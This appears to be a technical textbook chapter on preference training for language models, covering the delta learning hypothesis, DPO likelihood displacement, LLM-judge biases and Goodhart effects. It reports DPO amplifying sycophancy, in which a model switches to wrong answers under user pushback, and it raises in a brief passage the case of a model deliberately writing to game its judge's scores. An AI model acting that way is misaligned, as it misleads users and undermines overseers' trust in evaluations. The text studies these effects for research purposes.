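In the experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, good answers became harmful training data once they were paired with the model's own. Conversely, two mediocre answers can make a useful pair. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even if it could have written something better than either. According to the hypothesis, preference training on some pairs makes the model better than the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the model already writes and imitating it would not help.

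In a pilot experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, each paired with its rejected response, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

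### Replacing the judge with a smaller model

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the checkpoint that the Tülu 3 team had trained on GPT-4o's grades, and kept that team's prompts. One small model wrote all the chosen responses and a still smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge compared them. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
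|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, graded by GPT-4o | – | – | 63.0 |

The student did best when the model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the student itself. The two rows above that result support the hypothesis most clearly, because the student improved by 2.1 and 3.9 points even though both of its teachers were weaker. The 0.4-point lead over the Tülu 3 data means little, since both teams kept the best of several runs with different random seeds.

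More than a third of the 6.2-point gain came from the LLM-judged AlpacaEval 2, where the student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. But accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers, also rose from 31.2 to 42.6, so the student learned more than a style that LLM judges score highly.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the best row. Its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on them gave 62.9, so changing the other fifth brought no overall benefit. The size rule is also cheaper, since grading the original Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000.

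*Olmo 3* reports that size-labelled pairs and judged pairs improved different benchmarks, and that combining them worked better than using either alone, which gave the team a further reason to mix them.

### How large the gap must be

Geng and colleagues tested how much the gap matters by making a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average scores. The student's results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off.

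The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once the model that wrote them was as good as the student, a better one added little, and DPO with the 3B model's responses as the chosen ones beat supervised fine-tuning on the 72B model's responses. Pan and colleagues, who started from the same checkpoint, had found that the chosen response matters most. But they picked better or worse responses for each prompt, while Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote all of them. Geng and colleagues also compared only the best pairing for each chosen model, which could hide some of the effect of chosen-response quality.

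Two of the 21 pairings left the student worse than before training: the 72B model over the 32B model, and the 72B over the 14B. In both, the labels favored the larger model, which was better on average. But during training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely.

### Likelihood displacement

This joint fall in probability is called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss permits it as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 passes over 100 pairs. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437. The gap between them grew from 12 to 129, a large improvement as measured by the loss.

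Geng and colleagues suspect that displacement does the most damage when both responses are much better than the student's own. Lowering the probability of two good answers from 72B and 32B models would move the student away from good behaviour, while doing the same to weaker answers from 1.5B and 0.5B models would do less harm. This is only a conjecture, and displacement can't be harmful in itself, because it also occurs in runs that improve the model. But displacement does allow a model to rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly without writing better responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point formally.

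One proposed cause is similarity between the two responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several teams that reached this conclusion using different measures of similarity. Two answers that share most of their wording also share much of the computation that produces them, so an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and weakens the push against the rejected response once that push becomes harmful. This explanation would fit the failed pairings, since 72B and 32B models probably give similar answers. It may also be why CLAIR's minimal revisions achieved so little with plain DPO.

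*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) points instead to the rescaling factor that cancels in the derivation of the DPO loss. Suppose a model can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and trains on a single pair that prefers B to A. Training could change these probabilities to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.55. B is now more likely than A, so the loss has fallen, but C, which no grader has seen, has become the most likely response, and nothing in the loss discourages this.

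N-DPO modifies DPO by adding a penalty whenever the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, departs from its starting value. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO lowered the average on seven benchmarks by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0. N-DPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 25.0% compared with 21.7%.

Im and colleagues also found that under DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that dropped most in a response typically fell by about 10. A few such tokens can make a whole response extremely unlikely while the model's usual choices stay much the same. This may be why models often write better answers after DPO even though the chosen responses in the training pairs have become less likely.

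A third explanation concerns the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the derivation gives the same loss if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, usually two per prompt. Each response contributes a term π log(π/π₀), where π is its current probability and π₀ its starting one. Summed over all possible responses, these terms are never negative, and the sum is zero when the model hasn't changed. But a single term is lowest when π is π₀/e, or about 37% of its starting value, so a penalty that covers only two responses is lowest when both have fallen to that level. When reward is maximised under this penalty, both responses end at 37% of their starting probability or less, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

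To remove this incentive, they replaced the term with one that is lowest when π equals π₀. In their main experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass of DPO kept losing it in each of the next three. With the new loss, SquaredPO, 4.21% did. The chosen responses still lost probability on average, but much less of it, and the model's performance also declined less under long training. After a single pass, the usual length of a DPO run, the two methods performed about equally well.

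These explanations are compatible. The DPO loss permits displacement, and similar responses make it more likely. A developer with two close variants therefore has reason to track the log-probability of the chosen responses during training, as well as the margin.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The true rule is defined by θ*, a vector of length one perpendicular to the boundary. Any other model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. A model at 0° is always right, one at 36° is right 80% of the time, and one at 90° is right half the time, the same as guessing.

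There are two teachers, c and r, both with length one. For each input, training raises the probability of c's label and lowers that of r's. A single example changes the student by an amount proportional to

(label from c − label from r) · x

The update is zero when the teachers agree, even if both are wrong, so their shared errors cancel. When they disagree, it moves the student towards c's answer. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student in the direction v = c − r.

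The cosines of the angles that teachers c and r make with the truth θ* are α_c and α_r. The component of v along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever c is the more accurate teacher, no matter how bad both teachers are.

But v also contains errors that the teachers don't share. The student improves, at least at first, if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (s · v′)

where α₀ is the cosine between the student and the truth, s is the part of the student (scaled to length one) that is perpendicular to θ*, and v′ is the part of v that is perpendicular to θ*. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The product s · v′ on the right measures how far the teachers' unshared errors line up with errors that the student already makes. If they line up closely, training makes those errors worse.

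Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student when the dimension d is above 2,000. Training also has to stop in time, because a student that keeps moving along v eventually picks up the teachers' errors.

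The weak point is the assumption of random teachers. Real variants share training data and architecture with each other and often with the student. In the mortgage example, the newer variant is both the student and the chosen teacher. The condition then reduces to

α_r < ρ · α₀

where ρ is the cosine between the two variants. Suppose that the newer variant is right 80% of the time and the older one 70%. They must then agree on more than 76% of inputs, which means that the newer one has to be right in at least 71% of their disagreements. A bare majority is not enough, since training would also move the newer variant away from too many things that the older one got right.

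Geng and colleagues came close to this case when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model from the same family. The 8B model's average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. When they trained it with the labels reversed instead, the average fell to 63.2.

### Three headings over two

Nothing in this argument depends on the gap being one of quality. To test the idea on something easy to count, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in an answer. They took prompts from the Tülu 3 collection, added a request for bolded sections, and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of them. A program checked the counts. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts:

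| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |

Answers in the last dataset had at most three headings, about half as many as the model already used, so fine-tuning on the three-heading answers reduced the number. With DPO, the model learned from the same answers only that more headings were better, and its formatting increased until it put almost every word of some answers in bold.

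A small difference can grow this much because the formula for the best DPO policy, given in the previous section, raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the power 1/β. Suppose that two variants differ only in how often they open an answer with a compliment, with one doing so 60% of the time and the other 50%. If the student starts at 50% and β is 0.1, the best policy under the DPO loss opens 98% of its answers with a compliment. Real training moves toward that optimum but stops well short of it.

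A developer who always prefers the newer variant's answers teaches the model to exaggerate whatever consistently separates the two variants. Those differences may include accuracy, length, formatting or a tendency to give in to users.

Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during its DPO stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. The 7B version of Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. In the preference pairs labelled by model size, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone led to a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

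Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 pairs in the full set, or 0.004%, contained a factual correction by the user, and the chosen response did not give in wrongly in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. The ratio between the two teachers' rates did predict the outcome, and a developer can measure it before training. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

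Safety results fit this pattern less well. Tülu-3-8B-SFT resisted 90.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, but only 74.7% after training on pairs that preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to the 1.5B model's. Geng and colleagues note that the 3B model was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so training favored responses from the less resistant model. But Llama 3.2 3B was harder to jailbreak than the 1B version, and training on that pair still lowered Tülu's resistance to 82.0%. The prompts these datasets shared may be partly responsible.

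In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci and colleagues worked out how much a single trait gives away. If the chosen model shows the trait in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share p_r, then someone who looks at nothing else can pick out the chosen answer with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose one variant uses headings in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%. Headings alone are then enough to identify which variant wrote which answer in 75% of pairs, with a random guess when both answers or neither have them. Adding more prompts doesn't weaken this clue, because the new pairs carry it too. The clue can also be stronger within one kind of prompt, such as mathematics, than it is overall. Drawing responses from many models weakens it, because headings are then spread more evenly between preferred and rejected responses.

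Curci and colleagues got much worse results for small students than Geng and colleagues did. On average, single pairings lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score on four benchmarks by 0.14 points, while the original mixed data raised it by 4.80. Yet when Geng and colleagues trained the 7B model from the same family with Qwen 2.5 3B responses preferred over 1.5B responses, it gained 5.0 points and matched the model trained on mixed data. The studies used different students, model pairs and benchmarks, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. Adding more generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models Curci and colleagues tested.

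### The gap between models and the gap within a pair

The better of two models doesn't always write the better answer, so *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the gap between the models that write the responses from the gap between the two responses in each pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues studied mathematical reasoning, with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the student.

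Lee and colleagues varied the gap between models by keeping a weak 3B model as the source of rejected responses and using increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, but scores in science and programming improved as the gap widened. The researchers attribute this to better reasoning in the chosen responses, which an LLM judge had rated on five aspects. The judged gap in how well each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 to 2.01 points by the time an 8B model supplied the chosen responses, but only to 2.08 with a 49B model. These ratings therefore can't account for much of any improvement between the 8B and 49B models.

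One experiment tested how much correctness matters in preference pairs of mathematical solutions. It used a single 4B model's solutions to 3,500 problems to form four datasets: correct preferred to incorrect, correct to correct, incorrect to incorrect, and incorrect to correct. The student model started at about 71.1% in mathematics and improved on all four, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones helped most, but even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones helped slightly.

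The results don't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. If the same model wrote two correct solutions and no other criterion decided which one to prefer, the two should be equally well reasoned on average, so a dataset of such pairs should have no gap to learn from. The small gains could come from DPO training in general, or from keeping the best-performing checkpoint. In the heading experiment, which fully controlled the gap, equal pairs had almost no effect and reversed pairs had the opposite effect.

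Lee and colleagues also used the judge's ratings to select data. For one aspect of reasoning at a time, they kept the 5,000 pairs, out of 16,500, with the largest gap in ratings. On hard mathematics problems, training on the full set gave 60% accuracy, and training on the selections came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting by how well the steps followed from one another worked most consistently. Training on the smaller sets takes much less time, but Lee and colleagues compared them with the full set, not with a random 5,000 pairs. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, a random tenth of the data already gave most of the improvement.

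### Two models as a grader

Variant pairing uses two models to write the responses. One can also use two models to grade responses that neither of them wrote. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CDR*, score a response by its density ratio, which compares how likely it is under a strong model and under a weak one:

score(x, y) = log π_strong(y | x) − log π_weak(y | x)

Suppose the strong model gives one mortgage answer a log-probability of −180 and the weak model gives it −220. Its score is the difference, 40. If another answer gets −150 and −175, its score is 25. The first answer becomes the chosen response, even though both models assign the second a higher probability. Unlike the variant rule, this method can label two samples from the student, and it needs neither a trained reward model nor a judge.

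Xu and colleagues used 221 pairs of models from two families to label preferences, and tested the labels on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known preferences. The labels tended to be more accurate when the two models were further apart in quality. The untuned base model worked better as the weaker model than the checkpoint the stronger one was trained from, although DPO's theory suggests using that checkpoint. With instructions and examples suited to each type of prompt, a pair of 7B models reached 82.6% accuracy. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs labelled this way raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 22.9% to 40.7%.

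The density ratio is closely related to what a student learns from variant pairs. Blank and colleagues point out that when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Grading with that ratio should therefore carry the same risk. If the strong model gives in to users more readily than the weak one, answers that give in will tend to score higher.

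## How a grader's errors enter the training data

Every kind of grader makes mistakes, and the damage depends on which labels it gets wrong as well as how many.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose that two variants write equally good answers on average, and that the difference in quality between their answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. Variant A uses headings and bullet points, while variant B writes plain prose. The grader measures quality perfectly but adds 0.5 for formatting. It therefore prefers A's answer unless that answer is worse by more than 0.5, so it chooses A with probability

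Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%

The label is wrong only when A's answer is worse by less than 0.5, which happens in 19% of pairs. The noisy but unbiased grader in the earlier example, which also compared two equally good variants, had the same 81% accuracy. Its mistakes favoured each variant equally often, whereas here every mistake favours A.

More data makes up for random mistakes. If a grader flips 19% of labels at random, the average signal in the labels shrinks to 62% of its original size (1 − 2 × 0.19). The developer then needs about 2.6 times as many pairs (1/0.62²) to detect it equally well. With the formatting bonus, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. A's share of the chosen answers will usually fall between 60% and 78% in a sample of 100 pairs, and between 68% and 70% in a sample of 10,000.

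DPO would also exaggerate the preference, as in the earlier example of opening compliments, and the added formatting would not improve the answers.

### What a trained model inherits

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which errors spread beyond the training questions. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". Across 814 reinforcement learning runs, they used answer keys, LLM judges and graders with deliberately placed errors. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. For each kind of error, they divided its effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions:

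| Grader's error | Effect on new questions relative to training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts a random 35% of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

When a grader rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question only. Errors spread to other questions when they correlated with a feature the model could recognise there, such as the question's subject or the length of the model's own answer.

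Capital cities provided the clearest case. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which appeared in training. It still answered almost every question about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

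The judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct, because it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. Yue and Vance had set the threshold this high because the models never learned to abstain under a lenient judge.

An experiment to confirm the cause used a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only its 12 verdicts on former-state capitals. The model abstained on 5% of new questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and on 90% when it rejected them all. In both cases the model abstained on only 6–8% of all questions, so the overall abstention rate would not have revealed the problem.

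The difference between topics could also be larger in the trained model than in its judge. One judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

A jury of five judges deciding by majority vote did not prevent this. It was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but at the same strictness it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. The two models trained with it refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Voting removes mistakes that judges make independently, but these judges mostly made the same ones. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others usually did too. A more lenient jury rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but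 Yue and Vance did not train a model with it.

Errors spread over all kinds of question could do harm too. On one dataset, the grader rejected over a third of correct answers because they were missing from its answer key. Llama then abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model replying "I don't know" to everything. Because the errors always penalised answering and never abstaining, a model can learn from them to abstain.

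The graders' knowledge barely spread to new questions, where even the best-informed graders corrected only about one additional answer per hundred. These experiments used short factual answers and reinforcement learning, so it remains open whether blind spots spread the same way in longer writing. But the experiment with bold headings did show that preference pairs can pass on visible patterns.

### Length, formatting and position

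Since errors tied to visible features spread most easily, a judge's taste in formatting and length matters a lot. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured both with about 50 pairs of answers each. The two answers in a pair had essentially the same content, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the named feature, minus the share in which it preferred the alternative:

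| Judge | Markdown formatting | Greater length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Any gain in readability from formatting explains little of the first column. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. In ordinary pairs the bias would decide fewer cases, because differences in quality would often outweigh it.

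Studies disagree about whether judges favor longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in March 2026, and found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length. Every value was below 0.011, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which showed a strong bias toward padded answers in Soumik's test. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, in which length varies along with many other things. Their correlations are also suspiciously small, since chance alone would typically produce values around 0.02 with 2,391 pairs. It is too early to conclude that length bias has disappeared.

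Position bias is now small in many strong judges, but not all. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, so rerunning a comparison in the same order would not have exposed the bias, but swapping the two answers would have.

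Randomising the order of the two responses turns a grader's position bias into random error. A developer can also run the grader on each pair in both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts, but this can be expensive. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that graders from four older families of open models reversed their verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order was swapped.

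### Judges and their relatives

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model or its relatives. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's preference for its own answers may be justified. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, even though no judge graded its own output. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, mostly measured answer quality, so it made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, look unbiased.

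Familiarity is a likely reason that judges favor answers from their own model family. On average, they gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also supports this explanation. Ten models judged selections of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Their preference for their own selections disappeared when they had no information about who had made them.

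Hiding the author's name does much less with ordinary text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the name removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own medical answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found no significant family preference in a test with answers from three models.

Objective criteria don't eliminate the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether code would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, more often than any other judge. But it was 20 times as likely to pass failing code of its own as failing code from an unrelated model. On a benchmark of precise instructions, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

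A judge can show this bias even when it never grades its own answers, because a model trained on the judge's text comes to resemble it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned copies against one another.

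The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that this judge and a rival judge give that student. If the student's own judge gives it 60% and the rival gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The final score is the average for the two judges, each scored on its own student. With Mistral 7B as the smaller model, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. It isn't clear why the last pair showed no leakage.

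Follow-up tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair found less leakage when the judge was more distantly related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Model from another series in the same family | 2.8% |

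The leakage score was only 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini labelled pairs of answers and the student models learned from those labels through DPO. This set-up changed both the training method and the source of the text, so it doesn't show which change reduced the leakage.

Style again explains part of the effect. In another test, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

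This bias can act like the formatting bonus when a developer compares two variants. If the newer variant was trained on text from the judge or a closely related model, the judge may score its answers higher for that reason alone, which can also inflate the developer's reported scores.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones across many prompts, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee correct preference labels. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true qualities of 9 and 8, but the judge gives them 8 and 9. Two answers to a hard question have true qualities of 3 and 2, and the judge gives them 2 and 3. The judge's scores and the true qualities have a correlation of 0.95 across the four answers, yet both preference pairs would have the wrong label. The correlation is high because both sets of scores are much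 higher for the easy question than for the hard one, but each preference pair compares answers to the same question.

Real judges have a milder form of this problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Landesberg trained no models on these scores, but preference pairs depend on the same within-prompt ranking.

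Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. A developer who drops ties would lose those pairs. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, comparing the answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four candidates per prompt and a limited budget.

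Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four. Recalibrating the scores to match the reference also raised the correlation but hardly affected selection, because it kept the answers in the same order.

A grader's accuracy on pairs depends on the kind of pair. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 84% and 85% of pairs in MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama scored 66% and Claude scored 96%.

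### When weak annotators are good enough

Some graders with poor accuracy still produce useful training data. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) trained a model with only 125 million parameters on half of a dataset of 100,000 human comparisons, then had it label the other half. It agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of those pairs. They then trained a student with 1.3 billion parameters on the small model's labels. The student's gold score, which came from a much larger reward model, was 4.84, compared with 4.63 after training on human labels and 4.52 after training on GPT-4's.

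The kind of mistakes the small model made explains much of this result. When Tao and Li flipped human labels at random to get the same 60.6% agreement, the student scored only 3.91. Random flips at that rate shrink the signal to about a fifth of its size, so it would take about 22 times as many pairs to make up for them. The small model's errors were mostly on pairs whose answers were close in quality. On average, its preferred answer had a gold score 2.27 points higher than the other answer where it agreed with the human label, and only 0.36 points lower where it disagreed. The human labels were noisy too, and in 44% of the disagreements the gold model gave the small model's preferred answer the higher score.

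Weak labels should therefore work when the mistakes fall on pairs of nearly equal quality and don't follow a feature that the student can learn. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, made use of the first condition by weighting each pair according to the annotator's confidence:

weight = 2σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) − 1

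A score difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, while a difference of 0.2 gives 0.10. With an annotator trained on 20% of the human labels, this method beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Like Tao and Li, they used other models to measure quality, so a bias shared by the annotator and those models could go unnoticed.

Keeping only confident labels does not help when the second condition fails. If the developer with the formatting-biased grader keeps only pairs whose marks differ by at least 1 point, every remaining label is correct, but A's share of the chosen answers rises from 69% to 82%. This is because A's answer passes the filter if it is at least 0.5 points better, while B's has to be at least 1.5 points better.

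## Why optimising a score eventually stops improving quality

Stricter filtering gave the formatting-biased grader more influence over the training set, even though every label that passed the filter was correct. Something similar happens on a larger scale when a developer maximises a score, whether by training on it or by picking the best of many samples. Quality usually rises at first, then lags behind the score, and in many experiments eventually falls.

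### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a score diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. These mechanisms often occur together.

The regressional effect comes from noise. If an LLM judge's marks vary by a point or so from run to run, the answers with a 9 include many that deserved an 8 but scored higher by chance. If the judge marked the same answers again, they would average less than 9.

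The extremal effect appears when optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the developer checked the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. Suppose the answers in a reward model's training data run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are always better. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy that writes 900 words then gets a high score for an answer few people would want to read. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because the relationship between score and quality can change sharply outside the range the developer checked.

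The causal effect occurs when the developer raises the score without improving quality. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length predicts quality among existing answers, but training a model to pad its answers makes them longer without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selecting among existing answers can by itself produce the regressional and extremal effects, while the causal effect requires an intervention in how the answers are generated.

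The adversarial effect involves another party with different goals. A contractor who is paid for every answer that the judge marks 8 or higher has a reason to learn which phrases raise the judge's scores. A model that deliberately wrote to score well with its judge would be another example. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

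### What noise alone can do

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus noise, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. If a developer selects answers by score alone, then

expected quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

where Var is the variance and both gains are relative to an average answer. The reason is easiest to see when the two variances are equal. Nothing in the total then shows whether quality or noise contributed more to it, so on average each accounts for half of any excess. More generally, the best estimate of quality from the score is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Since the noise is independent of quality, that covariance is just the variance of quality.

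Let both variances be 1, and suppose the developer samples 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score is about 2.50 above average and its quality about 1.25 above. A perfect grader would have gained 1.77. The noisy grader therefore achieves 71% of the possible improvement, but a developer who takes the score at face value will think the improvement is twice as large as it is. (Pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest doubles the problem: the marks differ by 5.0 points and the true qualities by 2.5.)

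Always returning the best of n samples is itself a policy, and its KL divergence from the original model is

log n − (n − 1)/n

If a model draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, an answer that outscores a share u of the model's possible answers becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning answers gives the KL divergence from the original model, ln n − (n − 1)/n. For 16 samples, the divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats.

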